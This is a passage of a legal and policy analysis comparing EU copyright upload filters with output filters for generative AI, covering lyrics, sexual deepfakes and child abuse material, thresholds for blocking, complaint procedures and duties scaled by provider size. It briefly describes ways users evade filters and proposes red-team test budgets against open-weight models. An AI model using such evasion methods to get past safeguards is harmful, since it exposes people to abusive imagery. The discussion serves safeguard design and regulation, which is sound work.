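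- It must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content.
- It may target only works about which rightholders have supplied the relevant and necessary information.
- The host cannot be required to block content if it would have to make an "independent assessment" to find it unlawful.
- Complaints, human review and access to the courts must be available in addition to these limits.

The Court also noted that hosts need only make best efforts to keep unauthorised works off their services, whereas the wording of Article 17(7) requires a result, that lawful uploads stay available. The judgment is more sensibly read as meaning that a host should let software block only clear cases. No filter can keep every lawful upload available, so a literal reading would forbid the tools that the Court accepts as necessary.

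Brieske and Peukert, in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, find that the Court, its advocate general and the European Commission broadly agree that filters should block only manifest infringements and that restoring lawful content after a complaint is not enough. To tell manifest cases from ambiguous ones, a host can look at the length of the upload, the share of it that matches a reference file and how much the user has altered the work.

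A complete, unaltered recording needs no independent assessment. If a comedian uploads a video of himself singing new words over forty seconds of the same recording, somebody has to decide whether it is a parody. The host should let the video through and wait for a notice from the record company.

### Fifteen seconds and 160 characters

Germany had already turned this idea into rules that software can apply. Its act on hosts' copyright liability, printed as Bundesgesetzblatt's *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), creates a category of uses that hosts must presume to be lawful. An upload qualifies if it contains less than half of somebody else's work, combines that part with other content and uses the work only to a minor extent. A use is minor if it earns the user little or nothing and stays within these limits:

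- 15 seconds of film or video
- 15 seconds of audio
- 160 characters of text
- 125 kilobytes for a photograph or graphic, which the user may show in full

If the upload exceeds these limits but meets the other conditions, the host must tell the user about the intended block and let them flag the use as legally permitted. The flag keeps the upload online for the time being. For a three-minute song that the host has no licence for, the rules work like this:

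| Upload by a private user | What the host does |
|---|---|
| Holiday video with 12 seconds of the song | Publishes it |
| Review with 40 seconds of the song | Publishes it if the user flags it as lawful |
| Review with 100 seconds of the song | Blocks it, because it contains more than half of the song |
| The first 12 seconds of the song and nothing else | May block it, because the user has added nothing |

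The host tells the rightholder about each presumed lawful use. The rightholder can then complain, and an impartial person must decide within a week. A trustworthy rightholder can have the upload blocked during that week if a person has checked the upload and its availability seriously harms sales. If the rightholder asks, the presumption does not apply to films and live sport until their first public showing ends. The German government's draft, available in English as *Act on the Copyright Liability of Online Sharing Content Service Providers* (2021), did not include this exception.

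More than 1,200 musicians, including the band Rammstein, signed an open letter against the rule on minor uses, according to the guest post *De minimis uses and the German implementation of Art 17 DSM Directive*. The post also notes that staying within the limits does not make a use lawful, so a twelve-second clip may still infringe copyright. The limits determine only whether the clip stays online during a dispute, and Germany requires hosts to pay authors for the uses it presumes lawful. Rightholders make a modest concession, and the software does not have to determine whether a use is lawful, which it cannot do.

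The law changed little at first. Brieske and Peukert collected 514 documents from the German-language websites of eight hosts, including YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, between July and November 2021. All eight had complaint procedures, but none clearly offered users a way to flag an upload before the host blocked it. Brieske and Peukert did not upload test files, so the hosts may have done more than they announced, but users could hardly use an option they hadn't been told about.

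Brieske and Peukert attribute the blocking of lawful content to the sanctions hosts face. A host that filters too little can owe damages to a record company. If it repeatedly blocks lawful uploads, German law only lets users' associations seek an injunction. The host therefore saves money by blocking too much, even though the directive's text protects lawful uploads more strictly.

### How other countries transposed the safeguards

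Few governments followed Germany. COMMUNIA's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report*, a May 2024 comparison by a users' rights campaign group, found that 19 of the 27 member states had largely copied the directive's wording and left the design of the filters to the hosts. Italy, Spain and Lithuania kept disputed uploads offline during the complaint procedure. COMMUNIA considers this incompatible with the *Poland* judgment. The Court required lawful content to stay available from the start, so it is hard to see how a state could defend the practice.

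Besides Germany, four countries added rules to stop filters from blocking lawful uploads. Austria also protects small extracts and lets users flag their uploads. The Czech Republic allows automatic blocking only of content that is identical or equivalent to the protected work, and Sweden allows it only if infringement is highly probable. Bulgaria prohibits hosts from blocking lawful content, but its rule adds little to the directive because it gives no criteria for recognising such content.

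Some countries went further than Germany on sanctions. Austria's supervisory authority can fine a host that blocks lawful uploads "systematically and to a considerable extent". Swedish users can claim damages if a host intentionally or negligently fails to protect their rights. Czech law lets a consumer organisation demand a ban on the whole service, which COMMUNIA points out would also silence all its other users.

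### De Cock's objections to output filters

In a January 2025 article, Caroline De Cock asks whether any of this can work for generative AI. She lobbies for technology companies and non-profits, some of which may have a commercial interest in lighter duties, but her arguments still deserve an answer. They concern copyright, so they do not automatically extend to other prohibited outputs.

De Cock writes that a chatbot's answer is private by default, so the user has at most received an infringing private copy, and that a filter blocking the answer interferes with freedom of thought as well as freedom of expression. Someone may want to use a chatbot to explore an idea they would never publish.

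De Cock also argues that an output filter cannot account for the user's purpose because it acts before the user has done anything with the text. She therefore expects filters to suppress parody, pastiche and critique. She fears that they might also block outputs "in the style of" an artist, although copyright does not protect style.

Similarity does not prove infringement either, because a company may train a system to repeat its own technical manuals, and two texts can resemble each other by chance.

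### How far the objections hold

The privacy argument depends on whether the product publishes its outputs. De Cock thought systems rarely did so automatically, but a year later Grok was posting millions of pictures on X. Her argument is stronger for a private chatbot, though the Munich court in the GEMA case treated lyrics in ChatGPT's answers as reproductions whether or not anyone published them.

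Her point about purpose is now weaker for pastiche. In April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on a two-second rhythm sample that the producers of a German song had taken from the band Kraftwerk. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026) explains that a pastiche evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it and engages with it in a recognisable artistic dialogue. It is enough that someone familiar with the original can recognise this. Nobody has to establish what the user intended, so a reviewer could in principle judge a pastiche from the output alone.

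Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, argues that some AI outputs could meet this test, such as pictures that evoke Studio Ghibli's animated films. She would exclude passages that a model has memorised, because copying a work does not create a dialogue with it. Even genuine pastiches could fall outside the exception if they replaced the original in its market, since EU law does not let exceptions conflict with a work's normal exploitation. She also mentions a 2026 resolution in which the European Parliament wanted the Commission to prevent infringing AI outputs while keeping lawful pastiche available.

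Recognising an artistic dialogue requires an independent assessment. If legislators applied the *Poland* conditions to AI providers, the filter would have to block only close copies and allow noticeably different works. An index search for long runs of identical words does this quite well, since a parody with new words contains few such runs. A classifier trained to recognise an artist's style would be much more likely to cause the harm De Cock predicts. Her technical manuals example is easier to deal with, because the provider can exempt texts that the customer owns or has licensed.

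Quotation remains a problem for filters, since a quotation is by definition a close copy. One way around this is to apply the German limits, under which a chatbot could reproduce up to 160 characters of a song, or roughly 30 English words, whatever the user's purpose. This limit is higher than that of Microsoft's filter, which in 2024 treated anything over 11 words as protected. The provider would have to count characters across the whole conversation, because otherwise a user could obtain the full song in ten excerpts.

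Flagging transfers less well to chatbots. A German user who flags an upload knows that the record company will hear about it and can object. If a chatbot gave a complete song to anyone who claimed to be writing a review, the songwriter would not find out unless they were notified each time, which would expose private conversations. A flag might justify a somewhat longer extract, but not the whole text.

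Refused users also have alternatives that blocked uploaders lack. A critic can ask the chatbot for an analysis of the lyrics, look up the words on a licensed site and paste in the lines she needs. A user who is refused a parody can write it herself. An uploader whose video is blocked by the largest host may have no other way to reach the same audience. But the uploader still has the finished video, while a user who cannot draw may never get the picture she asked for. The alternatives therefore matter more for text, which most people can find or write, than for images. They matter less if every major provider uses the same filter.

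The argument from private creativity fails for child sexual abuse material, because such material has almost no lawful private use. With intimate images of adults, a filter can wrongly refuse an image that the person shown has consented to, but a user's promise to keep the image private is not a substitute for that consent.

### A prompt instead of a file

An uploader whose video is blocked can ask a reviewer to compare it with the reference file and decide, but a user whose request is refused often has only a prompt to show. If the provider stopped the request before generation, there is no picture to review. Running the prompt again may not help, because the same words can produce a lawful picture on one attempt and a prohibited one on the next.

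If an output filter made the decision, the blocked output existed, and the provider could keep it in case the user complains. This would make the review much better, but it conflicts with the advice to discard results immediately to protect privacy. The provider could keep the output for a day and delete it unless the user complains. It should not do this with suspected child sexual abuse material, which it may have no right to store and could not hand over in any case.

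A week is quick for resolving a dispute about a video that may stay online for years, but someone who needs an AI-generated illustration this afternoon will have given up by then. The main remedy for refused users therefore has to work within seconds, with human review for those who still care about the result.

Article 17(7) limits what a host may block for rightholders, but the EU ban on AI systems that generate certain sexual material does not limit what a provider may refuse to generate. The ban protects lawful pictures mainly through its definitions, which limit what the provider must prevent. Because its penalties apply only to failures to prevent the material, providers have a good reason to refuse more than the ban requires, just as hosts have a reason to block too much.

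### A complaint procedure for refusals

A workable procedure could begin by telling the user that a filter stopped the request and naming the category, such as song lyrics or intimate images. The message should not reveal which word or feature triggered the filter, because people trying to get past it would use this information. At present, a user may not know whether the system refused for legal reasons, misinterpreted the prompt or failed.

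The user could then explain the request or narrow it. Someone who asked for a drawing of a breast examination could say that it is for a health leaflet, and a slower, more accurate check would assess the picture together with the explanation. For lyrics, the chatbot could offer an extract within the permitted length. These steps could correct most mistakes without a human seeing the conversation.

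If the second check also refuses, the user could send the prompt, the explanation and any stored output to a person who must decide within a week. The user would have to agree to a stranger reading the conversation. If the complaint succeeds, the provider should release the stored output or try again with a corrected filter. A complaint about an intimate image of a real person could succeed only with reliable evidence of that person's consent.

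Reviewing complaints would probably take little staff time. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million outputs a day, the classifier wrongly blocked about 10,000 of them. If refused users complained as rarely as YouTube's uploaders dispute claims, a reviewer would get about 50 complaints a day. At ten minutes each, these would take little more than one person's working day. The other 9,950 or so wrongful blocks would go uncorrected each day, so the provider should treat a successful complaint as evidence about the filter, add similar requests to its test set and publish how many complaints succeeded in each category.

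German law contains two further rules worth copying. Users who repeatedly flag unlawful uploads as lawful temporarily lose the ability to flag, and an association can sue a host that repeatedly blocks lawful content. The right to sue would be particularly useful for generative AI, because hardly anyone will go to court over one refused picture. An association could collect hundreds of similar refusals and show that the filter regularly rejects lawful content such as medical illustrations. Fines like Austria's would give the provider a stronger reason to take this evidence seriously. These rights should also cover refusals under the provider's own policy if the policy exists to meet a legal duty. Otherwise, the provider could avoid complaints by relabelling its filter as company policy.

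### How much a wrongful block weighs

The right balance between blocking too much and blocking too little depends on how harmful each mistake is. Let h be the harm from letting a prohibited output through, w the harm from blocking a lawful one, and p the probability that a given output is prohibited. The expected harm is (1 − p)w from blocking the output and ph from letting it through, so the filter should block only if p is greater than w / (w + h).

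Sweden's rule for hosts implies a high value of w. If "a high degree of probability" means 90%, the rule treats wrongly blocking a lawful upload as nine times as bad as missing a copy. That weighting seems defensible for song lyrics too, because the songwriter usually loses little from one private copy and can still sue, while EU law specifically protects quotation and parody.

The other two weights below are invented, but they show how much the result can change. Both apply to the same service, where about 1% of the outputs flagged by the first classifier were prohibited. A second check raised that share to about 49%.

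| Output | Assumed harm of a miss compared with a wrongful block | Block if the probability exceeds | What this means for the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied lyrics | One ninth | 90% | Neither check is good enough; use an index of protected texts |
| Intimate image of a real adult | 19 times | 5% | Block only after the second check |
| Child sexual abuse material | 999 times | 0.1% | Block after the first check |

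Wrongful blocks of intimate images still matter somewhat, because they affect adults who want such pictures of themselves, illustrators of medical books and artists who draw nudes of invented people. A provider should run a second check to reduce these errors, but it should not wait until it is nearly certain before blocking an image, because the person pictured cannot undo the harm.

The lawful pictures blocked by a cautious filter for child sexual abuse material are mostly swimwear advertisements, medical images and pictures of adults who look young. Losing some of them is acceptable if it prevents even one image of abuse, but only when the filter does no more than refuse the picture. If the provider also closes the user's account or reports them to the police, a wrong alarm does far more harm, and a classifier whose alarms are wrong 99 times out of 100 is far too inaccurate. A trained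 person should confirm the suspicion before either step.

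## Scaling duties by size, volume and technology

A blocking threshold that depends only on harm is the same for a start-up and for the largest AI company, whereas the standard for hosts takes size into account. Article 17(5) of the European Union's copyright directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), requires courts to consider the type, audience and size of a service, the type of works its users upload, and the availability and cost of suitable means. The Council's 2018 draft also mentioned the amount uploaded.

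Size, volume and technology are proxies for things a court cannot easily observe, such as what a company can afford and how many people see the result when its filter fails. They work fairly well for hosts, but a generative AI provider can be tiny by most of these measures and still offer a very dangerous service.

### Three years, €10 million and 5 million visitors

Under Article 17(5), every host's duties depend partly on its size, and Article 17(6) adds fixed thresholds for new hosts. A host that is less than three years old and has a turnover below €10 million does not have to prevent works from appearing on its service in the first place. It has to prevent removed works from being uploaded again only if it averages more than 5 million unique visitors a month.

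Article 17(6) gives relief only to hosts that meet both the age and the turnover condition. A six-year-old site run by two people therefore gets none, however little it earns, and can only argue that its size makes an expensive filter disproportionate.

Turnover is a rough guide to what a host can pay, and it works fairly well for AI providers too. A company with little revenue cannot employ a large safety team, whether it stores videos or generates them. But some AI start-ups have raised a great deal of money before earning any, so legislators should probably consider funding as well.

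The age limit gives new companies time to develop a business. Under recital 67 of the European Union's directive, it should benefit only "genuinely new businesses", so an existing host cannot restart the three years by changing its name. Such restarts are a bigger risk with AI apps, because an image app can reappear under a new name with the same model and work as well as before. A video site that did this would lose its users' uploads and much of its audience. A new AI app can also be as capable as an old one from its first day, because its maker may have downloaded a finished model.

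Visitor numbers measure how many people could see an infringing upload, but for a private image generator they measure only how many might ask for a prohibited picture. The directive also uses the average for the previous calendar year, so an app that attracts 20 million people in February would not cross the limit until the following January. That is a long delay for an image generator, given that Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in eleven days.

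### What the Commission learned about small hosts

The directive required the Commission to assess the effect of Article 17(6) by June 2024. The resulting staff document, the European Commission's *Assessment of the impact of Article 17(6) of Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2024), mostly shows how little was known about that effect. Twenty-three member states answered a questionnaire, and only one knew of a host that qualified for the lighter duties. France had searched for such hosts and identified several large services, but no small one that qualified.

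The Commission also consulted companies and organisations. Of the 37 replies, 36 came from rightholders or bodies that represent them, one came from an organisation of start-ups, and none came from hosts. Three respondents said they knew of hosts that might qualify, and together they named six.

The available evidence doesn't show whether the lighter duties helped small hosts or hurt rightholders. Some member states praised the rule for giving start-ups time to grow in a market dominated by a few very large services, while several rightholders' representatives thought it put their rights at risk. Fourteen of them worried about abuse, and some alleged that hosts kept changing their legal form to stay within the limits, but the European Commission received only anecdotes. No member state reported a case of abuse, and nobody mentioned a complaint or a lawsuit. The rule was also still new in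 many countries, since six member states finished transposing the directive in 2023 and the last one notified its law in August 2024.

The replies did show that outsiders often cannot find out a host's turnover or when it started, and that hosts do not have to declare that they are using the lighter regime. A songwriter may therefore not know which duties a site has until a court asks. If legislators give small AI providers lighter duties, they should require companies to register before claiming them, and publish the register. This would cost an honest start-up very little and make it easier to spot one operator using a series of new names.

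### Sexual deepfakes on small sites

The best evidence against a size exemption comes from two audits published by the German policy organisation Agora Digital. For the October 2026 audit, Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, celebrity leaks or candid sexual pictures of women in public life. They built ten custom Google search engines, each covering 20 sites, and sorted the results without downloading the pictures.

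They linked 50 MEPs to this material. Four were men and 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The same person can appear in several rows of the table.

| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image, still online | 8 |
| A link to AI generation tools on a page with the MEP's biography or portrait | 22 |
| A page in the MEP's name, source pictures or a request in a forum | 11 |
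| A search result for content that the researchers could no longer find | 37 |
| A search result from a site that authorities had removed | 26 |

Shultz and colleagues conclude that the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. The Digital Services Act requires only very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks such as gender-based violence. The 200 sites are small and must act only after receiving a notice.

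The audit shows that a duty for large companies alone would leave out an active part of the problem, including pages that offer a politician's portrait next to a tool for undressing her. It does not prove that most of the harm is on small sites, because the researchers searched only those sites and could not find pictures on large social networks, in private messages or in chatbot histories. Most of the results were traces of content that had gone or may never have existed, and only eight MEPs appeared in live manipulated images. A site that displays or links to deepfakes also does not necessarily run the model that makes them.

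In an earlier audit of more people, *Who Gets Deepfaked*, Shultz (2026) searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments on 160 sites in July and linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography. To check the method, Shultz also searched for 100 invented names. Seven belonged to real adult performers and the others produced no results, so the hits for politicians were probably not just noise. A few obscure sites can evidently affect many people. Only 36 of the 160 sites produced any hits, and when New York prosecutors seized eight sites shortly before publication, this ended the exposure of 19 of the politicians.

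Even the most popular of these sites might stay below the directive's limit of 5 million monthly visitors. According to New America's *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*, the ten leading sites for explicit deepfakes had more than 34 million monthly visitors in 2023, an average of about 3.4 million each. Under recital 66 of the directive, only visitors in the EU count. One or two sites may have been well above the average, but most would have been below the limit.

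Large companies matter no less than small ones. X is a very large platform, and Grok probably made more sexualised images in January than many small apps make in a year. Size seems to be a poor predictor of how dangerous an image generator is. It better predicts how much testing, paperwork and staff the provider can pay for, so it should affect those parts of the duty but not the required level of protection.

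### Three ways to measure volume

For hosts, the number of uploads is a proxy for both the risk of copying and the cost of checking. According to a recital in the Council of the European Union's April 2018 draft, measures should achieve a level of efficiency "appropriate to the amount and the type of works" that users upload.

The cost of checking is a weaker excuse for an AI provider than for a host. A host may earn almost nothing from a video that ten people watch, but still has to compare it with every reference file. An AI provider already uses computing power to generate each picture, and checking the picture usually adds only a small percentage to that, so it should seldom make a profitable service unprofitable.

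Other costs hardly depend on volume. Even a service with few users needs someone to choose a filter, write test prompts and investigate failures. If this fixed cost is F a year, a service makes N outputs a year and each check costs v, the cost per output is F/N + v. If F is €30,000, the fixed cost per output is about 0.16 cents for a service that makes 50,000 pictures a day, and less than a ten-thousandth of a cent for a chatbot with 100 million outputs a day. High volume therefore makes prevention cheaper per output, which supports asking more of large providers.

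A legislator could measure exposure by counting outputs, users or requests for prohibited material. The three services below are invented, and the last row gives the number of requests for an intimate image of a real person.

| Per day | Large chatbot | Small image service | Business letter tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 million | 50,000 | 10 million |
| Users | 20 million | 5,000 | 1 million |
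| Share of prohibited requests | 1 in a million | 1 in 50 | None |
| Prohibited requests | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |

If duties rose with outputs or users, the letter tool would have heavier duties than the image service, even though nobody uses the letter tool to make sexual pictures. Scaling duties by the number of prohibited requests would correctly give the image service the heavier duties.

The number of prohibited outputs is Nqs, where N is now the number of requests, q the share that seek prohibited material and s the share of those that succeed. To keep this number below one a day, s must be below 1% for the chatbot and below 0.1% for the image service. The five people who run the image service would therefore need a safeguard that fails a tenth as often as the large company's, which is nearly the reverse of what the host standard would require of them.

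Counting requests also has drawbacks. A provider has to recognise a prohibited request before it can count it, so one with a poor classifier would report a low rate and might escape the heavier duty. A provider that searches more thoroughly could seem worse than its competitors. The rate also depends on the safeguards, since people who want such pictures will move from services that refuse to make them to services that will. So a high rate should lead to more testing and outside checks, but should not count as evidence of fault.

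A new service has no record of requests, so an authority could start from what the service lets people do. An app that edits uploaded photographs of people will attract more abuse than one that draws floor plans, and the authority can know this before either app has users.

A low number of prohibited requests should not excuse a provider altogether either. If an app received only one such request a day, the formula would allow that request to succeed every time. It makes no difference to the person in the picture whether the app made one that day or a thousand, so the law also needs a maximum success rate that applies to every service. Total volume matters more for song lyrics, because the owner loses little when one person reads a copy and is harmed mainly when many people do.

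### A duty that rises with technology

Both the host standard and the EU ban on AI systems that generate certain sexual material refer to the state of the art, so they become stricter without a new vote in Parliament. This is a great advantage when image generators and their filters change several times a year, but the weakness is that somebody has to define the state of the art.

Leaving this to the AI companies would let them set their own standard. Under Recital 71 of the directive, the Commission consults technology providers as well as users' organisations about good practice for hosts. This consultation is useful, but a company that sells filters has a reason to describe an expensive filter as essential.

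Formal standards are another option. The European Union's 2026 regulation requires the Commission to request them without undue delay for the requirements on high-risk AI systems, partly to lower costs for small companies. The ban on sexual material is in a different part of the AI Act, so a provider of an image generator cannot count on a standard for its safeguards. Standards also take years to write and may be out of date by the time they appear.

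An authority that tests systems itself is probably in the best position to define the state of the art. It could publish a list of measures that worked in its tests, with prices and test dates, and update it every year. Small providers could have a few months to adopt a new measure, but they would have to fix immediately any weakness that lets people make images of child abuse.

The list should include only tools that other companies can obtain. An excellent age classifier that a large AI company keeps for its own use shows what is technically possible, but a five-person company cannot install it. Article 17(5) sensibly accounts for this by referring to the "availability" of suitable means. Recital 12 does not use that word, so a small provider would have to argue that a measure it cannot obtain is not reasonable for its system.

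### Whether small companies can buy filters

A start-up organisation told the European Commission that even removing content could be a heavy burden for hosts because it required sophisticated technology. Some rightholders replied that every company could afford it. According to the Commission, neither side supplied evidence of the technology's use or cost. In its guidance on Article 17, the Commission partly avoids the question by accepting simpler and cheaper tools from new hosts that have to prevent notified works from being uploaded again.

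AI providers can already get some filtering tools cheaply. Facebook has published its image-matching algorithm, and Microsoft offers content filters to companies that build on language models. A small company that uses a large developer's model over the internet may also benefit from the developer's safeguards. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has to add its own filter and test whether it works with that model.

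Testing may therefore be a greater problem than the price of the filter. A five-person company can hardly think of every way people will try to get around its safeguards. The European Union's regulation gives member states until August 2027 to have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation, where companies can develop and test AI systems under supervision before release. Small companies get priority access to any EU-wide sandbox that the AI Office sets up. Such a sandbox could give them test prompts and expert help that they could not otherwise afford.

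If every small company buys its filter from one of the largest AI firms, the large firms gain influence over their competitors and over what people can create. A medical illustration that one filter wrongly blocks would then be unavailable almost everywhere. An authority could reduce this risk by accepting any measure that achieves the required result, including one that no large company uses.

Small AI providers that cannot afford a good filter can cheaply remove the dangerous function instead, an option that small hosts lack. A video site could avoid infringing uploads by refusing all uploads, but that would end its service. An image service can stop users from uploading photographs of people, or refuse to produce any nudity, and still operate, although some users will lose lawful pictures. A provider should therefore have to compare the costs of filtering and of removing the dangerous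 function before it can claim that prevention is unaffordable.

### Severity and capability

The host factors do not include how much harm an unlawful upload causes. Such a factor was unnecessary because Article 17 covers only copyright, where the worst result is normally lost income. The closest factor is the type of work, which could lead a court to expect faster action on a new film than on an old photograph. A rule that covers both song lyrics and images of child abuse has to distinguish between them directly. Severity should determine how often the safeguard may fail, and a small provider should not be able to use its smaller budget to justify weaker safeguards against more severe harms.

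Capability must also be a separate factor. A host's equipment has little effect on how harmful an upload is, but a generator that makes blurry cartoons cannot do as much damage as one that produces a lifelike nude from a single portrait. Parameter count is a poor measure of capability, because a small model trained on pornography may be better at producing such images than a much larger general model. It makes more sense to test whether the system can make the prohibited picture, how realistic the result is and how much skill the user needs.

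Such systems are easy to find. Shultz cites AI Forensics research from July on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found that the most popular image-editing tools there immediately carried out requests to undress people. An estimated 95% of the attempts to sexualise someone targeted women, and 6.7% targeted children. Shultz also found a downloadable model on the site associated with a politician's likeness. A company can offer such tools to the public without high turnover or many employees.

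### Control after an open-weight release

A developer that publishes an open-weight model loses most of its control over it. The developer can still correct or withdraw the version on its own download page, warn users, and ask sites that share models to remove dangerous variants.

Recital 12 makes allowance for this loss after release, but before release an open-weight developer should arguably have heavier duties than others. The developer of a hosted system can release it with a moderately good safeguard and improve it the next day. An open-weight developer cannot repair its model later, so it has more reason to test it properly beforehand. Bengio and colleagues reported that removing harmful examples from the training data can give protection that withstands later retraining much better than safeguards added at the end of training.

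The law also needs to specify the date at which the state of the art is assessed. A hosted service can adopt new filters as they appear, so an authority can judge it by current technology. The authority should judge an open-weight model by what was possible when the developer released it, because otherwise a careful release could later become unlawful through no fault of the developer. Each new version would have to meet the standard in place on its own release date.

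Developers have a strong argument against heavier duties before release. Anyone with enough time and computing power can retrain almost any model, so a duty to prevent every later misuse would effectively ban open-weight image models. This would be a serious loss, because researchers can examine these models, small companies can build on them without paying a large competitor, and people can use them without sending private pictures to anyone. The EU ban avoids this result by covering only outcomes possible without significant technical modification.

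An authority could make that limit more precise with a fixed test budget. For example, its testers might have one day, €100 of computing power and any tool they can download for free. If the testers can make the model undress people within this budget, the developer's safeguards are inadequate. The exact figures are debatable, but developers would know what kind of attacker they have to resist. A developer whose model cannot make realistic pictures of people would pass with almost no effort.

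Companies that build on an open model also need information from its developer. The European Union's regulation usefully requires a system's original provider to hand over technical documentation and disclose known limitations and failures when somebody turns the system into a high-risk one. The provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that nobody should use the system in this way. A rule for image generators would be better without this exemption, since a developer could avoid the duty with one sentence in its licence.

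### Three providers under both standards

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's portrait and asks for a nude picture of her. He could use any of the following:

- a chatbot from a company with a turnover of €5 billion, which trained the model and runs it on its own servers
- an image service that is one year old, has five employees and a turnover of €600,000, and runs an open-weight model
- the same open-weight model on his own computer, using a ready-made program that its developer released with it

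The chatbot and the image service have the same numbers of outputs and prohibited requests as in the table on volume. Article 17 covers copyright in uploads, so the host standard applies here only by analogy, treating the woman as the rightholder and her consent as the licence.

| Provider | Host standard by analogy | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | Best efforts to block pictures of people who have identified themselves in advance, and to prevent repetition after a notice | Safeguards that reliably prevent the picture, whether or not she has contacted the company |
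| Image service | No duty to block in advance; removal after a notice, although there is usually nothing to remove | The same level of prevention as the chatbot company, with a lower maximum fine |
| Model developer | Probably no duty, because it neither stores the picture nor shows it to anyone | Safeguards at release against foreseeable misuse; later corrections as far as an open release allows |

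The two standards lead to the most similar results for the chatbot company. Both require serious measures, but under the host standard the woman would have to identify herself before anyone made the picture.

The image service is exempt from almost all of the host standard because it meets the age and turnover conditions of Article 17(6) and its visitor numbers are far below 5 million. It would still have to make best efforts to obtain her consent. But if she refused, it would have no duty to block the picture in advance, so it could make the picture and wait for her complaint. That might be tolerable for a couple of years when what is missing is a music licence, but it is absurd for a sexual image. This is the clearest sign that legislators cannot simply transfer the exemption for small hosts to generative AI providers.

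Under the EU ban, the service has to find safeguards it can pay for. If each picture costs one cent to make, the two checks from the earlier example, which together increased computing costs by 1.1%, would add about €2,000 a year. With the €30,000 for testing, prevention would cost around 5% of turnover, which is burdensome but affordable.

This spending would not provide enough protection, though. In the earlier example, the two checks missed 3 of every 100 prohibited outputs. At that rate, the chatbot would produce about three prohibited pictures a day and the image service 30, or nearly 11,000 a year. The image service should therefore also refuse all nudity in edited photographs of people. This would prevent some users from making lawful pictures of themselves, and if it reduced the service's revenue by a tenth, the service would lose another €60,000 a year. A proportionality test based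 on company size would not lead to this result, because the service's five employees would be considered before its 30 prohibited pictures a day.

The two standards differ just as much for the developer, but for another reason. The host standard was written for companies that hold the unlawful file, and the developer never does. The EU ban can cover the developer's release because the release includes a ready-made program. If the developer had published only the parameters and the ban did not apply to that release, the image service would still have to comply, but the man might be the only person who could be held responsible for the picture he makes at home.

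If the image service removes a safety check that came with the model, it should bear most of the blame, because the developer could reasonably expect a business to leave the check in place.

### A minimum for everyone

The law could combine the two approaches by setting a fixed minimum for every provider whose system can make severe prohibited material and adding duties for large or heavily misused services. The EU's AI Act already does something similar for high-risk systems. Article 17, as amended in 2026, requires a provider's quality management to be proportionate to the size of its organisation, but every provider must respect "the degree of rigour and the level of protection required". Small companies may also use simplified technical documentation, but their systems must be just as safe.

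For sexual images, the minimum duties could be a cap on the share of abusive requests that succeed, a test before release, a way to report misuse and quick repair of known weaknesses. Providers that receive many prohibited requests would have to test more often and let outsiders check the results. The largest companies could also have to track new ways to get around safeguards and share what they learn with smaller ones, which would be inexpensive for them and very useful to everybody else.

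The best argument for a minimum duty for all providers is that abusers can choose their provider. If large chatbots must refuse and small apps need not, people will move to the small apps, and figures on the stricter rule will greatly overstate its effect. Shultz reports that producers of deepfakes moved to less visible places after authorities and operators closed several well-known sites. A minimum also removes the incentive to stay small on paper or reopen the same app under a new name. It gives vendors more reason to sell good filters at a low price, because more companies will need them.

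The main objection is that fixed compliance costs could harm competition. A cost of €30,000 is 5% of the image service's turnover but 0.0006% of the chatbot company's. If legislators add several such duties, small companies may leave the market to the firms that already dominate it. Some will comply so crudely that they also refuse harmless pictures. The sandboxes, simpler paperwork and tools that large companies must share would reduce this burden but not remove it.

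Enforcement is a harder problem. A five-person company in Berlin would pay for safeguards and lose customers to an anonymous overseas operator that ignored the rule. Shultz found that politicians in countries with specific deepfake laws were no less exposed than others, and attributes this to weak enforcement. The comparison is weak evidence about a duty on AI providers, since those laws mostly deal with images that have already been made. But it is a good reason not to expect much from an unenforced minimum.

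Shultz and colleagues therefore want due-diligence duties for app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars. A common minimum would help these companies, because they could ask any image app for its test results before listing it or processing its payments. This would be harder if the required protection depended on the app's age, turnover and visitor numbers, which these companies may not know.

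For copied lyrics, the case for a fixed minimum is much weaker. A small poetry chatbot that occasionally recites a protected verse does little damage, and its users could find the words elsewhere. Its provider could reasonably be given a few years of lighter duties if it registers, tries to obtain licences and blocks a song once the owner has supplied the text. The limits in Article 17(6) would be a usable starting point, but the visitor count should cover the last three months so that a chatbot that suddenly becomes popular does not keep the lighter duties for the rest of the year.
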